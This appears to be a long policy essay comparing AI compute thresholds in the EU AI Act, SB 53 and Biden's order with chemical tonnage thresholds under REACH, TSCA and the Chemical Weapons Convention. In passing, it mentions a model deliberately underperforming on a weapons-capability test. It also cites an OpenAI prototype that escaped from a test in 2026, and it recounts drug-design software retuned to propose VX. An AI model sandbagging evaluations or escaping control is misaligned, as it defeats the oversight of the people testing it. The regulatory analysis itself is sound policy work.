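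*Beyond Training* points out that the EU threshold and the revoked American one do not cover the computation a model uses to answer. It suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or makes many attempts. The second model would be below both thresholds. These figures are hypothetical, but the AI Act does leave this gap, because it counts only computation that enhances a model's capabilities before deployment.

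A legislator could not easily close this gap by adding expected use to the training figure, because the user often decides, after release, how long the model reasons. A test score can therefore be interpreted only alongside the reasoning setting used. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared Google's model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each at its highest setting. Both scored 53 on the firm's index, but Gemini wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000. These token counts don't show which model used more computation, because the number of operations per token depends on the model's size, which neither company has published.

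Training compute still matters when a model uses extra computation to answer, because a more capable model fails in fewer of its attempts at a task. A developer with a very large model can also let it reason for longer. So computation during use mostly weakens the inference that a model below the threshold has low capability.

### From test scores to dangerous capability

Heim and Koessler link capability with danger because many skills have both good and bad uses. A model that can help a company find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. A high score on a broad exam is therefore some evidence of danger, but the exam Mertens and colleagues used does not test whether a model can complete an attack or guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

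Developers assess each kind of risk separately. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has assessments for cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons assessment also covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. A model that did so could have a dangerous capability that its scores don't show.

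In another study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators measure general capability directly. Their method combines scores from several benchmarks into one number, giving most weight to the benchmarks that best capture what the scores have in common, and compares that number with a reference model's. This would catch a model like GPT-5 however little compute its developer used. Regulators could apply the method only once a model existed, and would need safeguards against companies that deliberately score low. Because the method measures general capability, it would also miss a model that is dangerous in one field and useless in the rest.

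#### Specialised models

Most of a general model's training compute goes to text unrelated to any particular danger. A specialised model needs only data from its own field, and it can be small because it doesn't have to learn languages, history or law. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of molecular data takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about one 17,000th of the EU's threshold. Such a model couldn't write a letter, but it might predict molecular properties better than a general model trained with thousands of times as much compute.

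In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues showed how little may separate a useful specialised system from a harmful one. Their company's software normally penalised toxicity when designing candidate drugs. When they rewarded toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Making the molecules would still have been a large obstacle, but the software's training compute would not have revealed the danger. President Biden's executive order addressed a similar problem by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

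Scaling laws predict that more compute will improve a model on the kind of data it learns from, so a molecular model trained with more compute should usually be better than one trained with less. But compute is a poor way to compare a molecular model with a chatbot, just as tonnage is a poor way to compare a face cream with a plastic, because the same amount can serve very different uses.

### How the evidence compares with that on chemicals

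AI researchers can train a series of models that differ only in compute and measure what changes. Toxicologists can't run the equivalent experiment, which would mean multiplying the national output of a softener by ten and measuring how much more of it appears in people's urine. Researchers therefore know that compute reduces prediction error, and by roughly how much, with more certainty than they know how production volume affects exposure.

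Chemical researchers can measure the outcome more directly than AI researchers can. Urine tests detect the substance itself, so they come close to measuring the exposure that the law addresses. AI benchmarks measure dangerous capability much less directly, and some contain faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 2 percent of the questions in one common mathematics benchmark were invalid, and 42 percent in another. Such errors make it harder to detect a relationship between compute and capability even where one exists.

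Researchers in both fields have only rough figures for the quantity that the law counts, whereas regulators can ask companies for exact ones.

The statistics don't show which of the two proxies is the better predictor, because the chemical studies explain differences in how much of a chemical people take in, while Mertens and colleagues explain differences in the log-odds of an exam score. The samples also cover different ranges. In the exam study, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, and compute would have looked less important in a sample of similar-sized models.

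Both bodies of evidence also include few cases near the legal cut-offs. The exposure studies contain hardly any chemicals made at around 10,000 kg a year. Most of the 809 language models came from a leaderboard of openly available models, few of which had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by March 2025. The language-model study also left out reasoning models, because the team had no data on the computation these models use while answering. Adding the ten excluded models reduced the estimated contribution of training compute to progress at the frontier, although compute remained the largest factor.

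## What volume and compute each leave out

Production volume is a proxy for exposure and training compute is a proxy for capability, so each covers only one of the two factors in the risk formula. A regulator who could predict exposure perfectly from a chemical's volume would still not know whether the chemical was toxic, and one who could predict capability perfectly from a model's compute would still not know how many people used it.

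### The argument in four steps

1. The expected harm from a substance or a model depends both on its hazard and on how much contact people have with it.
2. Production volume is evidence about exposure but not about toxicity. A company that makes 50 tonnes a year could be making a sweetener or a carcinogen.
3. Training compute is evidence about capability but not about reach. The figure is the same whether the finished model attracts ten users or ten million.
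4. The AI counterpart of a tonnage band is therefore a threshold of reach, such as a number of users, and not a threshold of compute.

By the same reasoning, the chemical counterpart of a compute threshold would be a rough indicator of toxicity that a company can obtain before testing. REACH has one in Annex III, which uses predictions from a molecule's structure to help decide whether some substances in the lowest tonnage band need the full set of tests.

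If the argument is right, we can infer little about one proxy from evidence about the other. For example, volume is a poor guide to differences in exposure between chemicals, but this is no reason to distrust compute, nor do accurate scaling laws justify relying on tonnage bands. However, each kind of threshold misses cases in which the danger comes from the factor it leaves out.

| | Few people come into contact with it | Many people come into contact with it |
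|---|---|---|
| High hazard | The nerve agent VX in a defence laboratory; the OpenAI prototype that escaped from a test in 2026 | The lead additive once common in petrol; GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025 |
| Low hazard | Xenon gas sealed in specialist lamps; a small language model that a student trains for a course | Glycerol in soap and toothpaste; GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 |

Legislators use volume to separate the table's columns and compute to separate its rows. For the models, "high" and "low" are relative to the leading models of the time. A volume threshold catches glycerol but misses the nerve agent VX, which is far more hazardous. A compute threshold can miss a model that is very widely used. GPT-3.5 took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users by November 2023, most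 of them on the free version, which ran on GPT-3.5.

Regulators cannot safely infer much about a chemical's toxicity from its production volume. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year of benzene and of vinyl chloride, and both cause cancer in people. If companies avoid very toxic ingredients in mass-market products, high volume is weak evidence of low toxicity, and the second step of the argument is slightly too strong.

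### Expensive models and popular models

The third step faces a similar objection. A developer that spends $140 million on a training run needs customers to recover the money, so high-compute models should tend to have many users. Compute would then be a proxy for reach as well as capability.

Companies that use more training compute probably tend to have more users, since the developers with the largest data centres also have some of the most popular products. The link is less reliable for individual models, which are what compute thresholds apply to. Larger models cost more to run. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 50 times as many operations per token as a model with 8 billion parameters, so a company with hundreds of millions of non-paying users has a strong reason to give them a small model.

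Training compute does not measure how many people use a model. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers and withdrew it from its developer API within five months. GPT-5, which very likely took less compute to train, went to every ChatGPT user. Some of the largest models may have no public users. In April 2025, Meta said it had used Llama 4 Behemoth, an unreleased model, to help train two smaller models that it had released.

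### How much reach matters for each kind of harm

A more serious objection is that the number of users may not matter much. A single copy of a sufficiently capable model could do enormous harm, so a regulator may lose little by ignoring how many people use it. The strength of this objection depends on the type of harm.

The harm from a chatbot's bias grows in proportion to its use, much as the harm from a toxic ingredient grows with the amount people take in. If a chatbot's slanted answers change the mind of one user in 1,000, they change ten minds among 10,000 users and 50,000 among 50 million. The harm from dependence also grows with use, because a fault in a model that 10,000 businesses rely on can disrupt all of them at once.

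*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, focuses on harms of this kind. Its examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation, one that reinforces gender stereotypes in stories, and one that spreads American cultural norms. These models can cause harm without being especially capable and without anyone misusing them. The researchers think such harms are almost certainly happening already, but that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

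Deliberate misuse is more complicated. If each user independently has a small chance *s* of causing a catastrophe with the model, the chance that at least one of *n* users does so is:

chance of a catastrophe = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Suppose one user in 10 million wants to cause a catastrophe, and that such a user would succeed one time in ten with a weaker model and every time with a stronger one.

| Users | Chance of a catastrophe, weaker model | Chance of a catastrophe, stronger model |
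|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 100 million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With these invented figures, how many people use the model matters about as much as its capability until it has tens of millions of users. Beyond that, at least one catastrophe is already so likely that adding users barely raises the chance. If no user could cause a catastrophe with the model, the chance would be zero however many people used it.

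The calculation probably overstates the safety of a small user base, because users are not a random sample of the population. Someone planning an attack will look for the most capable model and may steal a copy. A developer that checks who its customers are can reduce the risk without losing many of them.

Reach matters least when a model causes harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's prototype, for example, had no customers when it escaped. So although the argument from the risk formula is right about what the two proxies measure, it doesn't follow that AI laws should replace compute with a count of users. For a law about catastrophic incidents, such as California's SB 53, a proxy for capability makes more sense than a proxy for reach.

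### PFAS and the low-volume exemption

Chemical law has had decades to account for hazard, which production volume does not measure. The EPA has always been able to refuse a hazardous substance its low-volume exemption after a review. In December 2024 the agency barred PFAS, a family of persistent fluorinated chemicals, from the exemption. Since January 2025 it has rejected any exemption application for a new PFAS without examining it, even if the company plans to make only a few kilograms. The bar also applies to substances that are likely to break down into a PFAS or contain one as an impurity.

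The EPA stated that excluding PFAS from the exemption was "not a determination of risk for all or any PFAS". It excluded them because it usually lacked the data to judge them within the exemption's 30-day review. During that time, it can't order tests or attach the kind of restrictions it can impose after a full review. The EPA began to scrutinise PFAS applications more closely in April 2021. Between then and the new rule, it reviewed eight applications and found all of them ineligible. It classed each substance, or what it turns into, as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that it lasts in the environment, builds up in living things and causes harm. In five cases, it noted that this classification was uncertain.

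The exclusion therefore makes up for missing hazard data more than it responds to known hazards. It is itself a proxy rule that uses a molecule's structure in place of test results. The EPA still allows substances with only one fluorinated carbon to qualify for the exemption, because they are more likely to break down.

Industry objected that PFAS are too varied for a single rule. In a statement reprinted in Indian Chemical News' *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule* (2024), the American Chemistry Council cited the OECD as saying that the term "PFAS" does not indicate how harmful a substance is. It added that chipmakers, drug companies and aircraft manufacturers need small quantities of these chemicals, and that the rule would send the chemicals into an already slow review process.

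The EPA agreed that PFAS vary and that it should generally assess their risks case by case or in groups with similar properties. But it excluded them because it considered 30 days too short for a review, which could be true of a harmless PFAS as well as a toxic one. The complaint about delay is harder to answer, since a full review often takes years. The agency replied that it prioritized chemicals for semiconductors and reviewed them in a third of the usual time.

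The direct cost looks modest. The EPA estimated that filing a full premanufacture notice instead of an exemption application would cost a company about $61,000 more. For a company making the full 10,000 kg, that is about $6 per kilogram of one year's output, but for one making 100 kg it is about $610. At the earlier rate of roughly two PFAS applications a year, the industry would pay around $130,000 more a year, although the stricter policy announced in 2021 had probably already discouraged some companies from applying.

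The rule did not cancel older exemptions for PFAS. Companies had voluntarily given up 56 of them by April 2024, and the EPA said it might revoke others case by case.

But the EPA has also considered adding a production-volume threshold to a separate rule that requires companies to report the PFAS they have made. It asked for comments on the idea in November 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. A threshold would spare companies paperwork on small quantities, but the EPA would know less about PFAS whose hazards nobody has tested.

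### Persistent chemicals in closed systems

The 2024 rule also considers exposure for other PBT chemicals. The EPA must refuse an exemption if it expects the substance to enter the environment and potentially expose people or wildlife to an unreasonable degree. The agency expects to refuse most such applications. It generally expects to approve a PBT chemical that stays inside a closed system, such as in a chip factory, if workers are fully protected, consumers are never exposed, and the company can dispose of it properly.

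Alaska Community Action on Toxics and the Environmental Defense Fund challenged the rule in court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected their arguments and denied all three petitions against the rule. ArentFox Schiff's *No Ban, No Problem* describes the ruling as upholding case-by-case review instead of a categorical bar. Keller and Heckman, a law firm that filed a brief supporting the EPA for a trade association, explained that the agency may still assess new PBT chemicals through exemption requests instead of the longer full review.

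Three months earlier, the same court had given exposure much less weight in a case about decaBDE, a flame retardant already on the market. A different part of TSCA tells the EPA to restrict certain PBT chemicals, because Congress decided that their hazard was reason enough. The EPA had left decaBDE unregulated in waste water, recyclable goods and some other places. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the court held that this part of the law does not let the agency use low exposure to justify such gaps, and sent the rule back.

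### Smaller limits for more dangerous substances

A law can also keep a quantity threshold but lower it for more hazardous substances. The Toxics Release Inventory, a US register of industrial pollution, works this way. A factory in a covered industry normally has to report a listed chemical if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds a year. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) reports that the threshold is 100 pounds for PFHxS-Na, a PFAS that the EPA added in February 2026 after its scientists had settled on a toxicity value. For dioxins it is 0.1 grams, about a hundred-millionth of the normal threshold.

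The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets a yearly quantity above which a site must declare its activities to the authorities.

| Type of chemical | Example | Yearly quantity that triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | Sarin, VX | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2, strictest limit | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg |
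| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial solvents | 200 tonnes |

The highest limit in the Chemical Weapons Convention is two million times the lowest. Each country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The treaty deals with deliberate misuse, for which the total amount in circulation matters less than whether one group can get enough for an attack. A few kilograms of VX are enough, so a limit of 10,000 kg would not prevent one.

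The negotiators weighed each chemical's hazard against its peaceful uses. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but they set its limit at 30 tonnes because manufacturers need huge amounts of it. They also knew which chemicals they were dealing with, whereas a regulator assessing a new, untested molecule does not know which limit is appropriate.

### Nanomaterials and the trouble with mass

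For some substances, mass is a poor measure even of exposure. Nanomaterials consist largely of particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Grinding a powder until its particles have a hundredth of their former diameter produces a million times as many particles, with 100 times the total surface area, from the same mass. One gram of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, has a surface area of about 0.75 square metres when its particles are 2 micrometres wide and about 75 square metres when they are 20 nanometres wide.

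Particle size can affect health because particles react with the body at their surface, and finer particles have more surface area per kilogram. In rat experiments published in the early 1990s, Günter Oberdörster and colleagues found that titanium dioxide particles of about 20 nanometres inflamed the lungs far more than the same mass of 250-nanometre particles. When they compared doses by surface area, most of the difference disappeared. A kilogram of a fine powder can therefore be more hazardous than a kilogram of a coarse powder of the same substance, but both count equally toward a limit set in kilograms.

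REACH has required extra information on the nanoforms of registered substances since 2020, but its registration threshold is still based on tonnage. A company that makes 900 kg a year of a substance, all of it as nanoparticles, does not have to register it. France has a separate register for nanomaterials that starts at 100 grams a year, a ten-thousandth of the REACH threshold. The lower threshold covers more products, but 100 grams may still contain vastly different numbers of particles. In the United States, the EPA treats a nanoform of a listed substance as the same substance if the molecule is the same, so its maker does not have to file a premanufacture notice.

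### A lower compute limit for biological models

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, President Biden's executive order on AI used one unit of measurement and varied the threshold according to the suspected hazard. Its reporting duties began at 10²⁶ operations for most models, but at 10²³ for those trained primarily on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins.

A thousandfold reduction makes sense for specialised models, which need far less compute than general models to become good at their subject. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which is ten times the biological limit but a hundredth of the general one.

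The biological limit still left gaps both below and above 10²³ operations. Urbina's drug-design software, which proposed VX and thousands of other toxic molecules, needed far fewer operations than that, and it worked with small molecules, not biological sequences. A general model trained with 10²⁵ operations, 5 percent of them on biological data, would have used 5 × 10²³ operations on biology, five times the limit. The order would still not have covered it, because its training data was not primarily biological.

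The biological limit also depended on the subject of the data, not on what a model could learn from it. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, to make it less useful for designing pathogens, but a compute count is the same with or without those genomes.

The limit ended with the order in January 2025, and California's SB 53 adopted only the general threshold. The AI Act's compute threshold probably doesn't cover a model that handles only proteins either, since such a model is unlikely to count as general-purpose.

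### Designation by the European Commission

Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model presents a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant effect on the EU market. The Commission can correct for what compute leaves out by designating a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

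Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider. Several, such as the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, concern hazard. Two concern reach. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no figure. The other is the effect on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

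The presumption at 10,000 business users is weaker than the one at 10²⁵ operations, which by itself puts a model in the second tier unless the provider rebuts it. A model with 10,000 business users meets one criterion on a list, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment. The provider can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

The figure of 10,000 business users is low for a measure of market-wide impact, because the EU has over 30 million businesses and 10,000 is only about one in 3,000 of them. The measure is also crude, because a freelance translator and a bank with 20 million customers each count as one business user.

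Reach alone may not be enough for a designation. The Act's definition describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and mentions reach only as one way those capabilities affect the market. Under that wording, a mediocre model with 100 million users might not qualify. The preamble, however, joins capability and reach with "or", which suggests that reach alone could be enough. Röttger and colleagues think it is legally feasible to consider reach as one criterion among several.

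A law that required both high capability and many users would cover GPT-5 in ChatGPT but miss OpenAI's prototype. A law that required only one of the two would also cover the prototype, along with every popular model of modest ability.

### Counting a model's users

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people use each model, so Röttger and colleagues propose that the companies report it. They define reach as the number of people who directly give a model an input and get a response. Each month, a company that offers a model would report how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests, to leave out people who tried it once. The regulator would add up the figures for each model.

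Every large company that hosts a model would have to file reports, not only the model's developer. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers of open models, which anyone can download, may not know who uses them. A hosting company knows its own users. Requiring reports from all hosts would also help with models that reach the public through other firms' software. If an airline builds a chatbot on someone else's model, the model's host sees a single customer, but the airline can count everyone who uses the chatbot.

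Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either number. They reject easier measures such as downloads, press coverage and online searches, because these indicate popularity rather than use. Surveys would not work well either, since most people don't know which version of a model they are using. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

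Like tonnage, reach can change from year to year, so a model could gain or lose duties as its audience grew or shrank. But a user count measures exposure less completely than tonnage does, because people can't take in more of a chemical than is produced, while a model can affect far more people than use it. One employer that screens 200,000 job applicants with a model may count as a single user. Röttger and colleagues deliberately leave out such indirect contact, because otherwise the major models would reach practically everyone on the internet. They also leave out where a model is used, though a thousand users in hospitals may matter more than a million who ask for recipes.

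A threshold of reach would also need different duties. The AI Act's second tier requires a provider to protect its model from theft, which does nothing about political bias in a model that is already widely used. The duty to assess and reduce risks is more adaptable, and Röttger and colleagues suggest that providers could test for bias as part of it. REACH already matches duties to its proxy by requiring longer studies of chronic harm as volume grows. Bands of reach could similarly start with simple tests for bias and add long-term studies of users' beliefs, or plans for outages, as a model's audience grew.

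## How thresholds age and what they count

A company's tonnage can change every year, so a tonnage threshold can add duties as a product succeeds. A compute threshold can't, because a model's training compute is mostly settled before anyone uses the model. Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a given number of operations can produce a more capable model over time.

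### Duties that come with growth

Suppose the German maker of the printing-ink additive wins a large customer and raises production from 5 to 12 tonnes a year. Under Article 12 of REACH, reproduced in REACH Online's *Information to be submitted depending on tonnage*, the company must immediately tell ECHA what additional information it now needs, including the 28-day study and the other tests that start at 10 tonnes.

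The European Commission's draft regulation *duties placed on registrants to update their registrations* (2020) gives the company three months to start negotiating with a laboratory. Once the last test report arrives, the company has another three months to update its file, or twelve if the chemical safety report must also change. It can keep selling the additive in the meantime, so the evidence may reach ECHA more than a year after exposure has grown.

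In the United States, the low-volume exemption in the eCFR covers only 10 tonnes a year, so a company that wants to make 12 must first file a full premanufacture notice and wait for the EPA's determination. After that, it can usually increase production, even to 12,000 tonnes, without another notice, unless the EPA has set a volume limit for the substance.

A model does not cross a training-compute threshold by gaining users. If a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations goes from 10,000 users to 100 million, it stays below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though the European Commission could still designate it as posing such a risk. *Beyond Training* compared the existing compute rules and found that none imposes a duty for running a model, however much people use it.

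This is reasonable for a proxy for capability, because further training that may make a model more capable also adds to the compute total.

### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

Researchers agree that developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, but they disagree widely about how much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. The top of that range matches the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, though the median in that analysis is 16-fold.

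Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He says his guess might change from day to day.

If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023, an equally capable one in 2026 would need 10²⁵ operations divided by the cube of the yearly factor. The costs below are based on $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, as before.

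| Yearly reduction | Source of the estimate | Operations needed in 2026 | Cost of the chips' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.8 million |
| 3-fold | Low end in *The Closing Window* | 3.7 × 10²³ | $520,000 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10²² | $14,000 |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median | 2.4 × 10²¹ | $3,400 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 8 × 10¹⁹ | $110 |

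The bottom row is hard to believe, because if anyone could train the equal of a leading 2023 model for $110, hobbyists would be doing it. Comparing two real models gives a more cautious figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and scored higher on most standard tests. That is a sixfold reduction in compute over 21 months, or almost threefold a year. The true rate must have been somewhat faster, because V3 was the better model.

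The estimates differ so much because researchers have few data points and often have to guess the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example that leads to an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

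The savings may also be smaller for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better methods may therefore come from using those methods in ever larger runs. If so, a developer with a small budget would benefit less, and the lower rows of the table would be too optimistic. The experiments were tiny, though, and the study extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude.

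Even at the slowest rate in the table, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would now need far less training compute than the EU threshold. At Ho's best guess, it would need fewer than 10²³ operations, the Commission's guide figure for classing a model as general-purpose.

A kilogram of a given chemical, such as benzene, does not change in this way, although toxicologists may discover that it is more dangerous than they thought. A tonnage threshold can still age if companies switch to more potent substances. Sulfonylurea herbicides, introduced in the 1980s, work at around 20 grams per hectare, where many older products needed a kilogram or more. Pesticides have their own laws, but the same could happen with an industrial additive. Such a switch means a new molecule, which brings a new review, at least in the United States, whereas a more efficient training method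 can lower a developer's compute without any regulator hearing of it.

### Fixed danger or leading models

A compute threshold meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Legislators who want to cover only the leading models of the day have to raise it instead, because the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

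A threshold set at 10²⁵ in 2023 would have risen to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ by 2026 if it had followed the largest training runs. If it had followed a fixed capability, it would have fallen to 10²², at Ho's best guess. These figures differ by a factor of 125,000, or about 3,400 if the compute needed for that capability fell only threefold a year. A threshold that stays at 10²⁵ follows neither trend. Over time, it exempts increasingly capable models and covers more models that are no longer near the frontier.

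*The Closing Window* argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. The paper also concedes that this can't go on indefinitely, because governments can't monitor every small cluster. One H100 chip at 40 percent utilisation would perform 10²² operations in about 290 days. A law that lowered its threshold to that level to keep covering 2023-level capability would have to cover anyone who could run a single high-end chip for that long.

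Erben and colleagues prefer a compute threshold that follows the leading models, ideally picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced. They think following a fixed capability gets harder as efficiency improves. They recommended raising the EU figure to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They add that a regulator can assess only a limited number of models, and that society may adapt. For example, a model that can find software flaws is less alarming once defenders have used similar models to fix those flaws.

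This argument is weakest on adaptation, because how quickly people can adapt depends on the danger. Software companies can patch a flaw within days, but there is no comparably fast way to protect people from a new pathogen. If tests show that a 2023-level model could help someone make such a pathogen, the model doesn't become safer because forty newer models can do more. A high threshold would then only help regulators learn about a danger early, and they would need another rule, probably based on tests, for the cheaper models that follow.

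The AI Act leans towards covering the leading models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. California's SB 53 is less consistent. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by deaths and dollars of damage, but applies to "frontier" developers, a label that only has meaning relative to other developers.

### How many models exceed each threshold

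*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. Its median estimate was that developers would have trained 45 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent confidence range of 103 to 306 for 2028. The number of new models above the threshold also grows every year in the forecast.

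Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. The forecast of 45 for the end of that year therefore looks about right, though it can't be firmly checked. Only nine of the 33 have estimates that Epoch AI labels "high-precision". The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which should eventually give a better count. Figures for 2026 are mostly expectations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months.

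Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would only temporarily reduce the number of models covered. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ in its data to February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3, and projects about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The higher threshold would therefore cover about as many models in early 2027 as the lower one did in mid-2025. This delay of roughly a year and a half is also how long the largest training runs take to grow tenfold at five times a year. The early 2027 count would already exceed the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind, unless the regulator dropped models that developers have withdrawn.

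One option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which fits the target well. But whether one company's model is covered would then depend on what its competitors do. If a single company trained a model with 10²⁸ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷ and immediately release most other developers from their duties, although their models would be no less capable. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest following the general trend of leading models as a more robust alternative.

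The number of models matters because somebody has to read the evaluations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. That is fewer than one person for every two models if the unit has to cover 77 models, but more than two people per model if it has to cover 15. Developers run most of the tests themselves, but checking their safety tests properly is slow work.

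### Who can change a compute threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to capture a fixed level of capability, while more efficient hardware leads to larger training runs, which is a reason to raise it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the article contains no formula for adjusting the figure automatically.

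Erben and colleagues proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, what recent models can do and how far efficiency has improved. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Developers planning a training run want to know which duties will apply when it ends, and a threshold that changes every six months would make that harder to predict.

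California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EPA, by contrast, raised the low-volume cap in 1995 by changing its own regulation.

### Adding up tonnes

REACH counts tonnes "per manufacturer or importer". If twelve companies each make 9 tonnes a year of the same substance, each is in the lowest band, although together they make 108 tonnes. A single company making 108 tonnes would have to submit the 90-day study. People are exposed to the substance through all twelve companies' products, so tonnage per company is the wrong proxy for exposure.

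Since 2012, ECHA has added up the companies' figures and published a total tonnage band for each substance (ECHA, 2012). It leaves out confidential tonnages unless it can combine them with enough other companies' tonnages to hide each company's figure. The published total does not affect what any company must test.

The EPA comes closer to the right total because it considers the combined volume before granting a second low-volume exemption for the same substance. A company could therefore block competitors by obtaining an exemption and never using it, but the eCFR contains a rule to address this. If the combined exposure is the only reason to refuse the second company, the EPA writes to the first exemption holder. Within 21 days, the holder must either give up its exemption or certify that it has started production or will do so within a year of the end of its own review. If the holder doesn't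 answer, the EPA declares it ineligible.

A company can also reduce its tonnage to avoid an expensive study. Someone making 105 tonnes a year could cut production to 95 and avoid the requirements that start at 100. According to ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account* (2022), the agency accepts a move to a lower band even after it has sent a draft decision demanding data, provided the company proves how much it made or imported in the preceding calendar year. Once ECHA has issued the final decision, the company must supply the data even if it stops production. According to Cefic's *Guide for compliance with EU REACH Article 22(1)* (2025), later appeal cases call for an individual assessment and reject an approach based only on the calendar year.

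A model can't move down in this way, because its developer can't undo operations already performed. It can leave the EU's second tier only if the provider shows that the model's capabilities are limited or if the Commission raises the threshold.

### Adding up operations

Compute rules count operations per model, not per company. If a developer trains ten separate models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, all ten stay below the EU threshold. Counting per model makes sense because compute serves as a proxy for capability, and ten mediocre models together usually can't match one excellent model. Counting is harder when a model is built from other models.

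#### Fine-tuning

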